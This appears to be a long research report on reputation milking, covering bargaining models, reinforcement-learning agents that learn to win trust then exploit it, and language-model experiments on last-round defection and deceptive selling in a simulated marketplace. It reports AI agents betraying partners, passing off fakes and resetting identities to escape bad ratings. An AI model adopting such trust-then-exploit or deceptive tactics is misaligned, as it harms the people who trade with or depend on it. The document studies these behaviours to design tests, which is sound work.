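A does better by insisting on 0.5 than by bluffing for 0.8. When A demands 0.8, B gains only 0.2 by accepting, so B loses little by waiting.

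In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory and found that people did imitate obstinate types. But the participants made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the model predicts.

### One agent and many counterparts

An agent that bargains with one counterpart after another can carry a reputation from each negotiation to the next. *Gambling Reputation* (Lee and Liu, 2013) models a firm that faces an endless series of claimants, each of whom asks for a settlement. If the firm refuses, a court sets the payment, and the claimant bears a legal cost. The firm knows whether its cases are generally strong or weak, but claimants can judge this only from past settlements and rulings.

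In one of Lee and Liu's examples, the court awards 0, 2 or 4. In court, a firm with strong cases pays 1.85 on average and one with weak cases pays 2.15. The legal cost is 0.1. Once claimants are about 66 per cent sure that the firm's cases are strong, they ask for only 1.85, and the firm accepts. At lower levels of reputation, a very patient firm refuses to settle and risks a court award. An award of 0 raises by a quarter the odds that its cases are strong, and an award of 4 cuts them by a fifth.

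A firm that starts with even odds needs four more awards of 0 than of 4 to reach the threshold. If its cases are weak, it reaches it with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. It then pays as little as a firm with strong cases, and no further rulings can reveal that its cases are weak.

Lee and Liu compare this with the drug company Merck, which refused to settle a wave of lawsuits. It lost the first case in 2005, with a $253 million verdict, but kept fighting and won most of the cases over the next two years. It then settled 27,000 more for $4.85 billion, or about $180,000 each, far less than experts had predicted.

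In Lee and Liu's model, the firm seeks a reputation for having a good alternative to settlement, rather than for being stubborn. Either reputation survives a hard bargain but suffers from a concession. But an agent can lose a reputation for fairness by making a single harsh demand.

### Being both fair and firm

An agent can have a reputation for being both fair and stubborn if it insists on terms its partners consider fair and states them before they commit. For example, a seller might charge everyone 10 and never negotiate. An agent can also treat two groups differently, for instance by being generous to customers and fighting every lawsuit, as long as neither group expects the treatment the other gets.

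A good reputation is harder to exploit through hard demands when it follows an agent into several negotiations at once. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) models such a case and finds that an agent's concern for its reputation can leave it worse off.

A harsh demand destroys a reputation for fairness if future partners hear about it and expect the same treatment. Whether the current partner accepts the demand depends on its alternatives. Suppose an agent demands 0.8 of the gains from a deal, leaving its partner 0.2. A partner that can get 0.3 elsewhere will leave, even if it is certain that the agent will never back down. If switching would use up 0.15 of that gain, the alternative is worth only 0.15, and the partner accepts the 0.2.

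An agent can profit by being fair while its partners are free to leave, then bargaining stubbornly once leaving has become hard. Being able to choose another partner protects them most at the start, when the agent is still behaving well.

Even at the start, that protection can be incomplete. In *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets*, Atakan and Ekmekci study a market in which anyone who walks away must look for another partner. They find that obstinate agents substantially affect the terms of trade even when they are a negligible share of the market. The value of leaving depends on the terms the next partner offers, and that partner may also be obstinate or pretend to be.

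### What a score misses

A score that counts broken promises does not fall when both sides openly agree to harsh terms. The bookkeeping agent that raised its price from 10 to 13 did all the work it promised, and the customer accepted the new price. Its score remains perfect, so it stays above any selection bar and new customers keep trusting it. Hold-up therefore does not make the agent lose the "bond" that was supposed to deter it.

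A marketplace could publish the terms of deals as well as whether agents kept to them. Lee and Liu's claimants have this kind of information, since they see how much the firm paid in each settlement. Lee and Liu also consider letting the firm keep a settlement confidential. Secrecy would not help the firm if claimants took it as a sign that the firm's cases were weak.

Published prices can still mislead. In another of Farrell and Klemperer's models, customers may keep buying for many periods, and new sellers can enter freely. Suppose the chance that a customer returns, multiplied by the discount factor, is 0.9. With the same costs as before, new customers pay 7.3 and returning ones pay 10.3, an increase of 41 per cent. The seller loses 2.7 on the first sale and only breaks even over the whole relationship. A score that penalized every large increase would penalize this seller for offering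 an introductory discount, as well as honest sellers whose costs had risen.

Another remedy is to agree on the renewal price in the first contract. A later increase would then be a broken promise, which can count against the seller's score. But Farrell and Klemperer warn that a seller can exploit dependent customers through poor quality as easily as through high prices, and future quality is often hard to specify in a contract.

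### How hard do language models bargain?

A model's record of cooperation may be a poor predictor of how hard it bargains. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models on a range of standard games. In one bargaining game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens at the same time. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. When models bargained with one another, they demanded between 32 and 51 tokens, regardless of how often they cooperated in other games. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and aggressive bargaining are separate traits.

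The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Only 16 of the 25 models played against one another, and those 16 did not include four Anthropic models that cooperated 69 to 71.5 per cent of the time. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent in this game and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Since Anthropic's models were also among the more cooperative, how much a model cooperates and how much it demands may be related after all.

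These games do not test whether a model builds trust and then raises its demands. The models could not choose their partners, and no partner became more dependent on a model during play. The laboratory experiment by Embrey and colleagues does not test this either, because it concerns a reputation for stubbornness from the start.

A direct test would let a model trade repeatedly with partners who are free to leave, then make leaving harder in half of the runs. If the model raised its demands only in those runs, the increase would be a response to its partners' dependence. The experimenter could then vary whether future partners see the earlier terms, to find out whether the model demands less when its reputation is at stake.

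## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to build trust and then exploit it?

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, gradually favouring the actions that bring the most reward. Unlike the opportunists in economic models, who work out their best strategy in advance, it will milk its reputation only if it happens to try that strategy and gains from it. Researchers who test scoring rules usually write the cheater's strategy by hand or calculate it. These tests measure how much the cheater gains by milking its reputation, but not whether a learning agent would discover the strategy.

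Reinforcement-learning agents can learn to build trust and then exploit it. In a game with a single partner, a program trained only to maximize its earnings learned to repay its partner well at first and keep more of the money later. Experiments in which agents choose their partners have mostly produced cooperation, but in some of them the agents had no way to exploit the trust they had built, and in others nobody checked whether they did.

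### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use *Q-learning*. The learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of what it will earn in total, with later payoffs discounted by β, if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as it can. The situation, or *state*, is whatever information the learner receives, such as its partner's last act. After each action, the learner corrects its estimate:

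Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + β max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the payoff the learner just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the learner's highest estimate for any action in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines the size of the correction. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random to explore.

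In a variant of the earlier example, buyers see only the seller's last act, which decides the size of its next deal, and cheating on a large deal pays 6 instead of 8. Honesty still pays 3 on a large deal, while a small deal pays 1 for honesty and 2 for cheating. The seller has learned that cheating on a large deal is worth 6, and its other estimates are still 0. It has a bad record, so it gets a small deal, on which it happens to try honesty. It earns 1 and now has a good record. With a learning rate of α = 0.1 and a discount factor of β = 0.9, its estimate for being honest with a bad record rises from 0 to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 6) = 0.64. Of that increase, 0.1 comes from the honest deal itself and 0.54 from the expected payoff of cheating on the large deal that follows.

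With enough practice, the estimates settle at these values:

| Seller's last act | Estimate for honesty | Estimate for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| good | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| bad | 33.7 | 32.3 |

The seller therefore cheats when its record is good and behaves honestly when its record is bad. It earns an average of 3.5 a round, compared with 3 for always being honest. Nobody programmed it to deceive anyone, and its strategy consists of four numbers rather than an explicit plan.

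When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can calculate the estimates instead. This is *deep Q-learning*.

### What a learner needs to discover milking

The seller in this example can milk its reputation because its record is part of its state. If the state included neither the record nor anything else that changes with the seller's conduct, the seller would always be in the same state. The next state would have the same value whatever the seller did, so the two actions would differ only in their immediate payoff. The seller would learn to cheat every time and earn 2 a round, even though always being honest would earn 3.

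Some other methods avoid this problem by crediting each act with all the payoffs that follow it. But a seller that cannot see or remember its record still cannot time its betrayals. The best it could do here is cheat at random in a quarter of rounds, which earns about 3.1. To defect in the endgame, the seller needs to know how much time is left, since otherwise it cannot tell the last round from any other.

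The learner must also give enough weight to the future. In this example, milking is the best strategy if β is above 1/4, and constant cheating is best if β is below that. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) supports this condition for the trust-building half of the strategy. It studied agents that decide whether to contribute to a common pot, and found that cooperation is likely to emerge when the agents draw on past experience and also take a long-term view.

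Exploration has to last long enough for the learner to reach the large payoff. A learner that usually cheats and explores with ε = 0.05 behaves honestly in only 2.5 per cent of rounds, because half of its random choices are also to cheat. It will soon reach a large deal if buyers require one honest act, but if they require three in a row, the chance that any given three rounds will all be honest is about 1 in 64,000. The payoff must also arrive before the training episode ends, or the learner will never connect it with the earlier honest acts.

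Finally, the partners must not adapt faster than the learner. The seller can earn the 6 for cheating only while buyers trust a good record. If they learn to distrust it before the seller learns to exploit it, the seller's estimates will fall again.

### A program that learned to win trust and abuse it

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, met all these conditions in a version of the trust game. An investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and decides how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of it. Investors generally send more after a high repayment, so a trustee can earn more in later rounds by repaying a large share.

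Dezfouli and colleagues collected data from 232 people and used it to train a neural network to predict how investors behave. They then trained a trustee by deep Q-learning against this simulated investor, with the money it kept as its only reward. The trustee's inputs were the round number, the latest investment, the network's internal state (a summary of the investor's experience so far) and the probability that the investor would choose each level of investment. The trustee therefore had more information about the investor's trust than a real seller usually has. The simulated investor reacted to repayments within a game but did not learn from one game to the next.

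The trustee learned to repay generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and repay nothing in the last round. If an early investment was very low, it returned up to 75 per cent to encourage a larger one. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested it on 209 people, it earned significantly more than a second trustee they had trained to equalize the players' earnings.

This is reputation milking, because the trustee's behavior depended on its reputation with the investor and on how much time was left. But the reputation was private, since no later investor saw how the trustee had behaved. The investor could choose to send nothing, but could not switch to another trustee.

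In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with language models as investors and trained a separate trustee for each model. The trustee could take less from more cautious investors. An investor that sends nothing keeps 200 units over the game, while a trustee that receives everything and repays nothing earns 600.

| Investor | Trustee's average earnings | Investor's behaviour |
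|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 377 | kept investing despite low repayments |
| people | 273 | kept investing despite low repayments |
| Gemini-1.5 | 205 | invested moderately and earned 224 |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that the trustee had to keep making occasional high repayments, and the trustee still earned less than they did. Gemini's totals imply that it sent about 11.5 units a round and got back about 40 per cent of the tripled money, slightly more than the third it needed to break even. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that the same training method produces much less exploitation when the partner is slow to trust.

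### Learning to choose partners

The best-known experiment with partner choice found that selfish learners could learn to cooperate. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained a population of agents to play the prisoner's dilemma. They used the payoffs from the earlier example, except that defecting against a cooperator earned 4 instead of 5.

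At the start of each round, every agent saw every other agent's last move and chose a partner to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse, and any number of agents could choose the same partner. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing the game, and trained both by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. It explored in 10 per cent of its partner choices and 5 per cent of its moves. Its only reward was its payoffs in the game.

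In a comparison where a random draw paired the agents, they quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, the average over 14 runs went through four phases:

1. At first, agents had not learned to choose partners well, so cooperation brought no benefit and almost all of them defected.
2. From about episode 2,500, they picked partners that had just cooperated, and defected against them. Exploitation rose steeply.
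3. From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell as more agents learned tit-for-tat and defected against partners that had just defected. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at about episode 10,000, when 90 per cent of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game.
4. After about episode 15,000, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation, and the population was mostly stable.

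Cooperators became more common in the second phase because other agents chose them more often, so they played more games, some of them with other cooperators. Cooperation also depended on how often agents explored. With too little exploration, the population failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. When agents explored more, the population passed through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative.

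The exploiters in the second phase could cheat without good reputations, because they chose their victims and the victims could not refuse. Even an agent that had defected in every previous game could still find a cooperator to cheat. In reputation milking, the victim chooses the cheater because of the cheater's good record. The rise and fall of exploitation therefore does not show a population learning to milk reputations and then learning to prevent it, although it can look that way.

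### Why these agents could not milk deliberately

Each agent chose whether to cooperate based only on its opponent's last act, so it could learn only four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, or do the opposite of what the opponent last did. None of these depends on the agent's own record or on how many rounds are left. An agent could not learn to build trust by cooperating and then defect, because it had no information about when others had come to trust it.

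Anastassacos and colleagues chose this limit to make the strategies easy to interpret, and they showed, as intended, that partner choice can lead selfish learners to cooperate. But the experiment gives no evidence about whether these agents would also learn to build trust and then exploit it.

One of the four strategies can produce a similar pattern by accident. An agent that does the opposite of its opponent's last act will cooperate with a defector, which gives it a good record, and then cheat the next cooperator. But it is responding to its opponent's last act, and would behave the same way if its own record were different. This strategy disappeared early in training.

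Giving the agents their own last act as an extra input would probably not have been enough either. Suppose all the other agents play tit-for-tat. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 4 when it defects with a good record, then 0 when it cooperates to repair that record. It averages 2 a round, while steady cooperation earns 3. The payoffs meet a standard condition for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that two rounds of mutual cooperation earn more than one round of exploiting a partner plus one of being exploited. Milking becomes attractive when a good record brings larger deals, as in the seller example, or when an agent loses less by repairing a bad record.

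The one-act record also penalized some honest behaviour. An agent that defected to punish a defector looked uncooperative in the next round, so others were less likely to choose it. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and still benefited from tit-for-tat players punishing defectors. For part of the training, they earned the most.

### When learners have to agree on what a reputation means

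Reputations are harder to learn from when their meaning is not fixed in advance. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) removed partner choice and gave each of ten agents a reputation of 0 or 1. Each episode had 200 games, with agents paired at random for each game. Cooperating reduced a player's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by b.

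In the first experiments, a central authority assigned reputations by a rule called *stern judging*. An agent got a 1 for cooperating with a partner that had a 1 or defecting against one that had a 0, and a 0 otherwise. Theory predicts that this rule can sustain about 70 per cent cooperation at b = 5 among agents that copy successful neighbours. The Q-learners cooperated far less. At b = 5 they cooperated hardly more than under a rule that gave every agent a 0, and even at b = 10 they reached only about 40 per cent.

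A reputation is useful only if others respond to it. If most agents ignore the labels and defect, a learner gains nothing by earning a 1. Anastassacos, García and colleagues therefore added agents with a fixed strategy of cooperating only with partners that had a 1. When these made up 20 per cent of the population, the learners reliably learned the same strategy. Another remedy was to reward an agent partly for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. With this reward, only 5 per cent of the agents needed the fixed strategy for cooperation to reach at least 90 per cent.

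When the learners also had to assign the reputations, cooperation reached only about 80 per cent, even with half the population fixed and the extra reward. An agent cannot exploit a good reputation where reputations mean nothing, so the failure of ordinary Q-learners to cooperate here does not show that they would not milk one.

The study lists 16 possible strategies that depend on both the agent's reputation and its partner's. One is to cooperate only when the agent's reputation is 0 and the partner's is 1. Under stern judging this is a milking strategy, since the agent repairs its reputation and then cheats the next partner whose reputation is 1. However, the study describes the learners' state as only the partner's reputation, so it is unclear whether they could have learned this strategy. It would also have earned only half as much as steady cooperation against partners that cooperate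 only with agents whose reputation is 1, because it earns b and −1 in turn, an average of (b − 1)/2 a round.

### Agents that can see their own score

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that agents judged on one act could "dishonestly signal prosocial intent" by cooperating occasionally to attract a partner and then exploiting it. They note that the earlier partner-choice experiment did not explore this.

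In their own experiment, Dasgupta and Musolesi scored each agent over its whole life. Cooperating added 1 point, defecting subtracted 1, punishing a defector added 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3. In some populations, each of five agents used these scores to pick a partner at the start of an episode, then played ten rounds with it. Training lasted 2,000 episodes, and they repeated each experiment 20 times.

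All these agents saw their own last act. In populations where outsiders could punish, they also saw their own score, so they could have learned to cheat when it was high. Because the score covers an agent's lifetime, a short spell of cheating barely lowers it. Leaving punishment aside, an agent that cooperates throughout the first 1,000 episodes has at least 10,000 points. If it then defects in all ten rounds of an episode, it loses only 0.1 per cent of them. It might fall behind rivals that kept cooperating, but it would stay far ahead of any agent with a poor history. The agents did not see the round number, so they could not have learned to defect only in the tenth round.

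The published results are averages over whole populations, so they don't show whether any of these agents built trust and then exploited it. The measure of how often agents chose cooperative partners would not reveal this either, because it counts an agent as a cooperator if it cooperated in most rounds of the previous episode. An agent that defected in four rounds out of ten would still count.

Punishment also complicates the comparison. A punished agent lost 3, and in the main experiments an agent that punished a defector gained a net 2. The populations learned to cooperate under these payoffs, but when the punisher lost 3 instead, none did, even with partner choice and public scores. So the threat of immediate punishment, rather than concern for future interactions, may have kept these agents cooperating. In populations where victims could punish but agents could not choose partners, small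 cycles of defection and punishment appeared after episode 750. These cycles were in the population's average behaviour, so they do not show that any agent was exploiting a good score.

### What more recent experiments add

Partner choice can also mean the freedom to leave. *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024) studies agents that can leave a partner and take a randomly assigned one instead. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) explains mathematically when such freedom promotes cooperation. Its agents use *policy gradient*, a method that directly adjusts the probability of each action and credits an action with all the payoffs that follow it in the episode.

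In one of their rules, two partners stay together only if both have cooperated. Let b be the payoff from mutual cooperation and c the extra gain from defecting. For episodes of two rounds, cooperation rises on average if

b × (variance of the agents' cooperation rates) > 2c.

Variance in how often agents cooperate matters because keeping a cooperative partner is valuable only if a replacement would probably be worse. If all agents cooperated equally often, a new partner would be as good as the old one, and defection would spread. Defection also takes over if partners must always stay together or always separate.

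Russell and colleagues prove results about how cooperative a population becomes, but their model rules out milking. Each agent cooperates with the same probability in every round, so it cannot build trust by cooperating early and then defect.

*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) gives reputation a larger role in learning by rewarding agents directly for a good reputation. Each agent's state is its own last act, so it could learn to alternate between cooperation and defection. But its neighbours on the grid see only their own last acts, so they cannot respond to its reputation and it has no trust to exploit.

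In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), agents with high reputations explore less than those with low reputations, and so avoid losing reputation through defection. This makes milking harder to discover, because an agent has to try defecting while its reputation is high to learn how much reward this brings. A company training an agent to maximize profit would have no reason to restrict exploration like this. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) also makes learning depend on reputation. Its high-reputation agents give more weight to what they learn from neighbours, while its low-reputation agents rely mainly on their own experience.

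In two further studies, agents learned how to judge one another. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), defection earned higher rewards at first, but cooperation overtook it as agents learned to assign suitable reputations to their neighbours. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes COOPER, a method that uses only the game's payoffs to learn both how to judge others and how to respond to those judgements. Cooperation and shared norms emerged together when the agents trained with one another. Agents that keep learning how to judge others might notice milking and start to penalize it, but a rise in average cooperation does not show that they did.

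Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, built agents for the board game Diplomacy that could agree on joint plans. Agents that broke their agreements gained an advantage over those that kept them, but the advantage was much smaller when the others punished breaches. This is some evidence that betrayal can benefit artificial agents, but it doesn't show whether they learn to earn trust first.

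The main experiments therefore differ in what they can show about milking:

| Study | Can agents choose partners? | What can a learner see of its own standing? | Evidence on milking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | no | its partner's likely behaviour, and the round number | found |
| Anastassacos and colleagues, on partner choice | yes | nothing directly | agents could not represent it |
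| Russell and colleagues | yes, by fixed rules | nothing | agents could not represent it |
| *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* | in some populations | its last act, and sometimes its score | possible, but nobody looked for it |
| *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* | no | its last act | possible, but there was no trust to exploit |

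None of these is a study that gave learners both the means and a reason to milk a public reputation, checked each agent's behaviour and found no milking.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would put learning sellers in a market where buyers choose them by their public records and can refuse to deal. A good record would have to bring larger deals or more of them. The test could start with the earlier example, in which milking earns 3.5 a round and constant honesty earns 3 when buyers see only one past act. When buyers see two and require both to be good, milking earns 2.7, so honesty is better for a patient seller. The experimenter would therefore know in advance when a competent learner should milk.

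The buyers should at first follow a fixed rule. Half the sellers would see their own record, and the other half would see a random one instead. If cheating rises after a run of good acts only among sellers that see their true record, and only where milking is profitable, those sellers have learned to milk. The experimenter could confirm this by stopping all learning and changing only the record a seller sees. A milker would switch from honesty to cheating when a bad record became a good one.

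If no seller milks its reputation, the sellers may never have discovered the strategy. An experimenter could test this by starting some sellers with the milking strategy and letting them continue learning. If they keep it while the others never find it, the obstacle is exploration. If they abandon it even though it earns more, the learning method is at fault.

The buyers would then start learning too, at speeds that vary between runs. Milking might persist when they learn slowly and disappear when they learn quickly, or it might return in cycles as buyers become less cautious. Separate runs could test for endgame defection by giving sellers the number of rounds remaining, while other runs end at random. The results of every run should show how often each seller cheats at each level of its own record, since a population average could hide a few successful milkers among many honest sellers.

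## Do language-model agents build trust and then exploit it?

Some language models cooperate while a partner can still retaliate and then defect in the last round, a pattern called endgame defection. The evidence for other kinds of reputation milking is weaker. Models have cheated buyers, tried to repair bad ratings and opened new identities, but published studies have not tracked one agent as it earns trust, exploits it and earns it back. There is also little published evidence on whether models deal honestly in small matters in order to cheat in large ones.

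A language model can time a betrayal without the long practice a reinforcement-learning agent needs. Its training data usually include discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and its prompt may state how many rounds are left. The main uncertainty is whether it will use this knowledge to exploit a partner that trusts it.

### Betrayal in a known last round

The clearest evidence comes from Affonso, whose 25 models also played ten games in which the group does best if its players cooperate. Four of the games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The results cover 7,668 sequences of ten rounds. In every round, the prompt gave the payoffs, all earlier moves and the number of rounds, so it was always clear how many rounds were left.

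| Model | Sequences | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2% | 1% | 1% |

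Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 ninth rounds and in none of its tenth rounds. Defecting only in the last round is the most profitable strategy against a tit-for-tat partner in the standard prisoner's dilemma, earning 32 points compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as likely to cooperate in round 10 as in round 9. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, so it earned no trust to exploit. People fall between these extremes, with 10 to 20 per cent typically still cooperating in the last round of the experiments that Affonso cites.

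Affonso labels a model a "strategic exploiter" if it cooperates more than half the time in round 9 and less than a tenth of the time in round 10, the last round. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't qualify because they cooperate no more than half the time in round 9, but their cooperation drops just as suddenly in round 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9. Endgame defection is therefore not limited to the models that meet Affonso's definition, or to models from one company.

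The samples for the leading models are small. Every model in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only scripted partners, meeting each script once per game. That is enough to show the sudden drop, but not to compare individual games or partners. If the sequences are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for last-round cooperation is 0 to about 6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and about 45 to 68 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

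The models also cooperated selectively, which the averages don't show. Some scripts always defected, and others punished a single defection for the rest of the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 77.5 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 2.8 per cent of the time after its partner defected. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92.8 and 4.5 per cent. Both models mostly cooperated with partners that cooperated, and the difference between them appeared at the end.

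None of these models could choose a partner or use a good record to attract one. Each played all ten rounds with one assigned partner, and no later partner saw what it had done. The results therefore concern trust within one relationship, as in the investment game that Dezfouli and colleagues used.

### A planned betrayal or a noticed deadline?

A model that defects in round 10 may have cooperated earlier to build trust it could then exploit. It may instead have cooperated to avoid retaliation, then defected because retaliation was no longer possible, without having planned to. The ten choices are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the model planned the betrayal.

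The payoffs favour the simpler explanation. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds earns 27 points, while betraying in the final round earns only 2 points more than cooperating would. A model therefore has reason to cooperate even if it isn't planning to betray.

Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues, in which an opportunist protects its reputation until the end is near. The models' written reasoning gives this reading some support. Gemini 3 models often mentioned "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. But a model can write about trust without planning to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.6, which usually cooperated to the end, used the word "trust" about as often as Gemini 3 Pro did (3.9 and 3.8 times per 1,000 words).

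Searching the reasoning from the early rounds for plans to defect in round 10 would be more informative. A stronger test would make early cooperation unprofitable in itself, as in the earlier example of an adviser who loses 1 with every honest report on a small matter and waits for a lie worth 50. A model that was building trust for a later betrayal would accept those losses, while one that cooperated only to avoid retaliation would have no reason to.

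If nobody reveals which round is the last, a model that only reacts to deadlines becomes safer to deal with, but one that plans ahead could still betray its partner before the end whenever a deal was large enough.

The Claude models' cooperation in the final round also has two possible explanations. Affonso suggests that their training may have made cooperation a goal in itself, and fairness and mutual benefit appear in their reasoning even in round 10. But Affonso accepts that they may just not have been inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

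### The effect of instructions and model versions

Whether a model stays loyal in the last round may depend on its instructions. Affonso's sample prompt contains a description of the game and a request for a choice, but no instruction to maximize points. A company using an agent to trade would probably include such an instruction.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the models played a game only once, all except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The last round of a longer game offers the same incentives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected in these single-round games, although it had cooperated in 32 per cent of Affonso's last rounds.

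Claude Opus 4.6 also behaved less cooperatively under such an instruction. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play a restaurant game in which each diner orders a cheap or an expensive dish and all five split the bill equally. Each diner gains 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8 each.

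Each model's prompt included the instruction "maximize your outcome". Five copies of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.00 per round, because they ordered the expensive dish almost every time. This is a reason to doubt that the same model would keep cooperating in a last round if its owner had told it to maximize profit. The comparison with Affonso's results is imperfect, though, because cooperation is harder to sustain among five players than between two.

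Cooperation also varied by model version. Over all rounds in Affonso's tests, it fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Even neighbouring versions differed, with 56 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 36 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations of models, and these results are a poor guide to their behaviour.

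### A market run by language models

Lei and colleagues studied a setting closer to an online marketplace. In their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. The researchers ran each version five times. The sellers' only goal was to maximize their total profit. Buyers saw each seller's count of good and bad ratings and the quality it advertised, but learned the true quality only after paying.

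The market set the prices, so a seller could cheat only by labelling a low-quality product as high-quality. As in the trust game described earlier, a fake earned the seller 6, while a genuine high-quality product earned 4. Fakes were also cheaper to make, so with its budget of $18 a round, a seller could make either four genuine high-quality products and earn 16 or nine fakes and earn 54.

Sellers in this market gained nothing by building trust before exploiting it, because bad ratings did not reduce their income. The buyers had ample money and bought every product on offer, and prices did not depend on ratings. A seller could therefore have cheated on every sale from the first round and lost nothing. However, the sellers' prompt included the statement that a higher rating "may attract more buyers", so they could reasonably have tried to protect their ratings at first.

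The sellers cheated much less than they could have. In an average run they sold 357 products, of which 216 were genuine high-quality products, 95 were low-quality products with honest labels and 46 were fakes. Together they earned 1,234, but they would have earned 1,600 if they had all spent their budgets on high-quality products and sold them honestly. The results therefore do not show skilled exploitation of the market, although some sellers cheated without being told to.

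GPT-4o's behavior may not be typical of other models. Tewolde and colleagues found that it was the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of their single-round games, and it also earned the fewest points in them. A more capable seller might have noticed that its ratings did not affect its sales.

Lei and colleagues built on an experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which language-model sellers dealt with human buyers. Those sellers, too, advertised deceptively when ratings were the only check on them. Lei and colleagues mention another simulation by Erlei and Meub, in which language models with reputations trade expert services. Customers often cannot judge such services even after paying, so ratings may be less reliable than for products whose quality becomes obvious.

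### What the sellers said and what they did

In every round, Lei and colleagues also asked each seller five questions about exploiting the rating system. The seller chose between an exploitative answer and an honest one. The questions and answers did not enter its memory, so they could not affect its later choices in the market.

| Opportunity | Chose the exploitative answer | What the question asked | What happened in the market |
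|---|---|---|---|
| leaving the market | 100% | whether to sell low quality if this were the last round | no jump in low-quality products in the last round |
| identity reset | 63% | whether to wipe out many bad reviews and start again | about 11 resets per run |
| early rounds | 43% | whether to sell low quality before buyers can see any history | low-quality products peaked in round 1 |
| uneven deal size | 23% | whether to cut prices to gain a high score quickly | sellers could not set prices |
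| delayed ratings | 16% | whether to act dishonestly before bad ratings appear | not reported separately |

The 100 per cent result measures whether GPT-4o can recognize an incentive to cheat when someone points it out. Lei and colleagues asked the seller to imagine that the market was about to close and that its reputation "will be deleted", and then offered low quality as a way "to maximize profit". They interpret the result as a sign that every seller planned to cheat at the end, but it does not show that the seller had a plan before they asked.

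The sellers' behaviour did not match their answers. Together they made an average of 48 low-quality products in round 1 and 10 to 13 in each later round, including the last. If all ten sellers had spent their final-round budgets on fakes, they would have made 90. The 10 to 13 include honestly labelled products, so the number of fakes was probably even lower. The sellers' prompts showed the current round and the total number of rounds, so they could tell which round was last.

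In rounds 8 to 10, deceptive themes made up a larger share of the reasoning sellers gave for listing fakes. That share can rise without any increase in the number of fakes.

The peak in round 1 is the opposite of what reputation milking would produce, because no seller had earned any ratings yet. Some sellers may have been exploiting buyers' lack of information, while others may have been trying out cheap products with honest labels. The round-by-round counts combine the two, so they don't show which was more common.

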